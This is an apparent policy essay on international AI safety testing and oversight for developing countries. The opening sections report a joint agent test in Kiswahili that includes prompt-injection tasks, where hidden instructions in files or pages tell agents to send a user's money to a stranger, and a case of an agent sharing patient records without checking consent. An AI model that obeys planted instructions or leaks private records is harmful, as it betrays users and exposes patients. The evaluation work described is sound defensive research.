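The third test, in July 2025, examined agents instead of chatbots. The institutes gave two models simulated tools and asked them to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages, again including Kiswahili. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were ordinary requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group needed care, such as a request to post a batch of tweets that included a password.

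Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them. These tasks covered tricks such as phishing and impersonation. Kenya's institute also analysed the Kiswahili results reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). An agent passed a task if it refused a harmful request or completed a harmless one safely.

| Kiswahili tasks | Number of tasks | Larger, closed model passed | Smaller, open-weight model passed |
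|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal request, fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
| Criminal request, private information | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, private information | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| Ordinary request that needed care | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

The larger model was clearly better but still had serious lapses. For example, it agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. A Kenyan hospital would want to know this before giving an agent access to its files.

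The comparison between languages is much less certain. Across both models, agents passed about 40% of tasks in English and 35% in Kiswahili. With 312 results in each language, the difference has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points by a rough calculation, so it could be due to chance. Translation errors also broke some of the tools. Agents also failed if they could not complete a harmless task, so a fail did not always mean dangerous behaviour. Some passes may be just as misleading, because agents sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction.

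Automated judging worked badly in Kiswahili. The two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers on about 40% of the tasks, whereas in the second test the disagreement had been 5% or less. The two tests used different judges and different kinds of task, so part of this gap may not be due to the language. Even so, a country cannot yet rely on a model to mark Kiswahili agent tests.

That makes Kenya's contribution valuable, and it need not be expensive. Singapore ran the tests for everyone, so Kenya did not need its own powerful computers. Testing two models on 156 tasks produces 312 records for a Kiswahili speaker to read, which would take 52 hours at ten minutes each.

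A separate part of the third joint test measured models' skill at cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office and two other network members ran this part, and that Kenya helped with the analysis. Some of the findings could save a small institute money. Running each task more than five times did little to reduce the uncertainty in the results, so an institute could have halved the ten attempts per task with little loss of precision. Letting a model process more than a million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt hardly improved its success rate. These findings may not hold for newer agents, which can make better use of long attempts.

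### Whether developers changed their models

The reports on these tests do not mention any developer changing a model in response. Vij and colleagues offer "potential learnings" for developers, including advice to train and test models in the languages of the countries where they sell them, but do not say whether anyone followed this advice.

The design of the tests made a response unlikely. The institutes wanted to improve their methods, and most of the models were already available for anyone to download. They also hid the models' names or scores, so a Kenyan ministry could not use the results to choose a supplier or embarrass a bad one. Anonymity probably made it easier for ten members to agree to publish, but it also removed the reputational pressure that brought clothing brands into the Bangladesh Accord.

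A member could repeat a test and publish the names itself. The second test's prompts are public and work with Moonshot, the free testing software that Singapore used. But developers can train on public questions, which raises a model's score without necessarily making it safer. Kenya could publish its methods but keep a new set of Kiswahili questions private.

The Network has since turned to writing guidance. Its first full guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how independent evaluators can choose an existing test, get a model's best performance, control costs and check automated marking against human judgment. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of that year's meeting in Seoul, describes the guide but mentions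 no new joint test.

The guide is useful to a new institute but covers only a narrow part of the work. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and how to interpret the results. A ministry deciding whether to buy a model most needs help with interpretation. France's institute has published advice on what to test when money is short. It recommends first asking what decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with a light test and going deeper only if that finds something.

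### The systems that nobody audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, think institutes like these are looking in the wrong place. They searched for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty published in ten years. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms, many of which help decide who gets welfare, medical care or a visit from a social worker.

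One of their own audits shows the kinds of flaws that can go unnoticed. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model for finding children at risk, which drew on data about 3.9 million children. Its developers had picked the outcome the model could predict best, which was whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. But many abused children never enter such a programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training and testing data did not include that age group.

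The model's headline score of 0.94 measured how well it ranked children overall, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about a quarter of the children who were later separated. False alarms would also have been common, because the event affected about 3 children in 1,000 and the system flagged the riskiest 5%. If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag 195,000, of whom about 8,500, or one in 23, would enter the programme.

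None of the Network's tests would have found this, because the system was not a frontier model and its faults came from one country's records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that most poorer countries, unlike rich ones, have no other kind of scrutiny to rely on.

The Network's third joint test was about fraud and leaked personal data, so describing the institutes' remit as frontier risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is too narrow. However, the test used simulated tools and did not examine a system that a real hospital or bank was using.

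#### Why the Network might still be right to test models

Joint testing saves the most when countries need the same test. Many countries use the same few general-purpose models, so one good test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks can serve them all. An audit of a welfare system has to be redone in each country because records and laws differ. The table shows the difference for 20 countries, using invented figures.

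| Invented figures | Test of a shared model | Audit of each country's welfare system |
|---|---|---|
| Work that all the countries can share | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Further work in each country | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost to a country acting alone | $2.02 million | $120,000 |
| Cost to each country if 20 share | $120,000 | $101,000 |

Pooling cuts the cost of the model test by 94%, but it cuts the cost of the welfare audit by only 16%. It therefore makes sense for an international body to concentrate on models, as long as someone else audits the local systems.

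A weak state can also audit those systems more easily than it can inspect a frontier model, because it owns the records, employs the officials who use the systems and can stop using them. Outsiders may still be unable to audit them. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access.

#### Money or skills

Galdon Clavell and Magaard see the shortage of audits as mainly a funding problem, because auditors will appear once someone requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects.

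Their own work gives some support for this. The institution that funded the child-welfare model asked for the audit, and Eticas got broad access to the data. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published an audit of another system, Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. The audit found that the system was particularly likely to underestimate the danger to women aged 18 to 39. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The project teams shared documents, code and data voluntarily, and many of the problems were cheap to fix because the systems were still new.

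However, a funder's influence has limits. The commissioning institutions never published the child-welfare audit, so outsiders do not know whether the government fixed the model. Funders would need to require publication as well as an audit. Audits by an outside organisation also do not prove that funding would produce local auditors. Eticas sells this kind of work, so it would benefit if funders took its advice.

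### Building auditors in developing countries

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together AI companies, researchers and civic groups, puts more weight on skills and equipment. Its report by Dias, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, draws on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It recommends five steps:

- Decide what to check, starting from a national assessment of AI risks.
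- Choose suitable methods, such as testing, auditing or certification.
- Build capacity through training, equipment and steady public and private funding.
- Set criteria that are specific enough to apply but can adapt to local conditions.
- Cooperate with other countries to share knowledge and costs, and to gain more say in international bodies.

The choice of risks matters because countries have different problems. Dias reports that AI-assisted fraud is a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry about AI's environmental effects and about control over indigenous languages and data. An imported test can miss local concerns. A widely used American test for social bias covers categories such as race, religion and disability, but not caste. To adapt it, Indian researchers had to check and rewrite the questions, have people confirm that they made sense locally, translate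 them into seven languages and design new measures before they could begin testing.

A shortage of computing power is another obstacle. Dias cites a study that found that 75% of the world's AI chip clusters were in the United States, and many of the people she interviewed called the shortage a major problem. It probably matters less for testing a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, than for testing an open-weight one, but a large test of a hosted model can cost thousands of dollars in access fees. The Network's approach, in which one member runs the test and the others supply the languages, avoids much of the equipment problem.

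Dias suggests that countries could begin with easier work, such as checking whether a company has sound procedures for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are sceptical of such checks. They call certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a low bar because it covers an organisation's processes and documents rather than how its AI behaves. A country with very few specialists could reasonably start there, as long as it did not present certification as evidence that a model was safe.

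The report also mentions fear of diplomatic backlash as an obstacle. This fear is a good argument for joint work, since a large country would find it harder to punish a whole region than one small state for publishing unfavourable test results.

### Designs for pooling oversight

#### A regional institute

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union are the obvious hosts for a shared institute. ASEAN's leaders backed the creation of an AI safety network in 2025, and Singapore already has the testers and software to support an institute. The African Union has a continental AI strategy, and a 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the fund is for infrastructure, talent and AI companies, so a testing institute would have to compete with all three for money.

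The cost would be modest for most members. If a regional institute cost $10 million a year, an equal share for each of the African Union's 55 members would be about $180,000. Getting them to pay may be harder, because a country that contributed nothing could still read the published results. The institute could encourage contributions by letting paying members choose which models and languages it tests.

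A regional institute would have no automatic right to inspect a model. Its members could request access together, or agree that their ministries would buy only from developers that grant it. The institute would also take time to set up. The African Medicines Agency took six years to open, although its members already had national regulators to build on.

#### The United Nations panel and dialogue

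In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research and reports on it, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss AI policy. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, whereas the Network has one African member. But neither UN body tests models or can demand a developer's records. The panel could still help by drawing attention to evidence from poorer countries once someone produces it.

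#### An international agency

In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the agency that monitors nuclear programmes. The new agency would monitor national regulators, which would oversee developers. Countries without an approved system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips.

The threat of losing access to chips would be serious because developers need them. But the few countries that control the supply would hold most of the power to make that threat, and a poor country could lose access because it could not afford a regulator. A fair version would impose few requirements on countries where nobody trains frontier models, or would help pay for their regulators.

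#### Certification of whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than individual companies, whose oversight of AI met agreed standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal draws on international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

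This arrangement would appeal to a weak state because it could rely on the certificate without inspecting the developer itself, and its market would have more influence as part of a common ban. Enforcing the ban would be difficult, however, because a customs service that struggles to value imported goods such as televisions would have to find out whether a company had used uncertified AI to design them.

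#### How the designs compare

| Design | Who pays | Who grants inspection access | Who can impose a penalty | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Network | Each member funds its own institute | Developers, under separate agreements with some members | Nobody through the Network, though the EU's AI Office has its own powers | Ten members, joint test reports and a first guide |
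| Regional institute | Member states, perhaps with donors | Developers, unless members make access a condition of buying | Member states, through lost contracts, fines or blocks | ASEAN leaders' support for a safety network, and the African Union's strategy |
| UN panel and dialogue | UN members and donors | Nobody | Nobody | Both bodies, created in 2025 |
| International agency | Member states | National regulators, which the agency monitors | National regulators, backed by countries that control chip exports | A proposal |
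| Certification of jurisdictions | Member states | National regulators in the developers' home countries | Importing countries and chip exporters | A proposal |

Neither of the two proposals with the strongest penalties is likely soon, because both need the cooperation of the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI. A regional institute does not need US consent and could begin by running the Kiswahili agent test on the models that East African ministries already use and publishing the results with the models' names.
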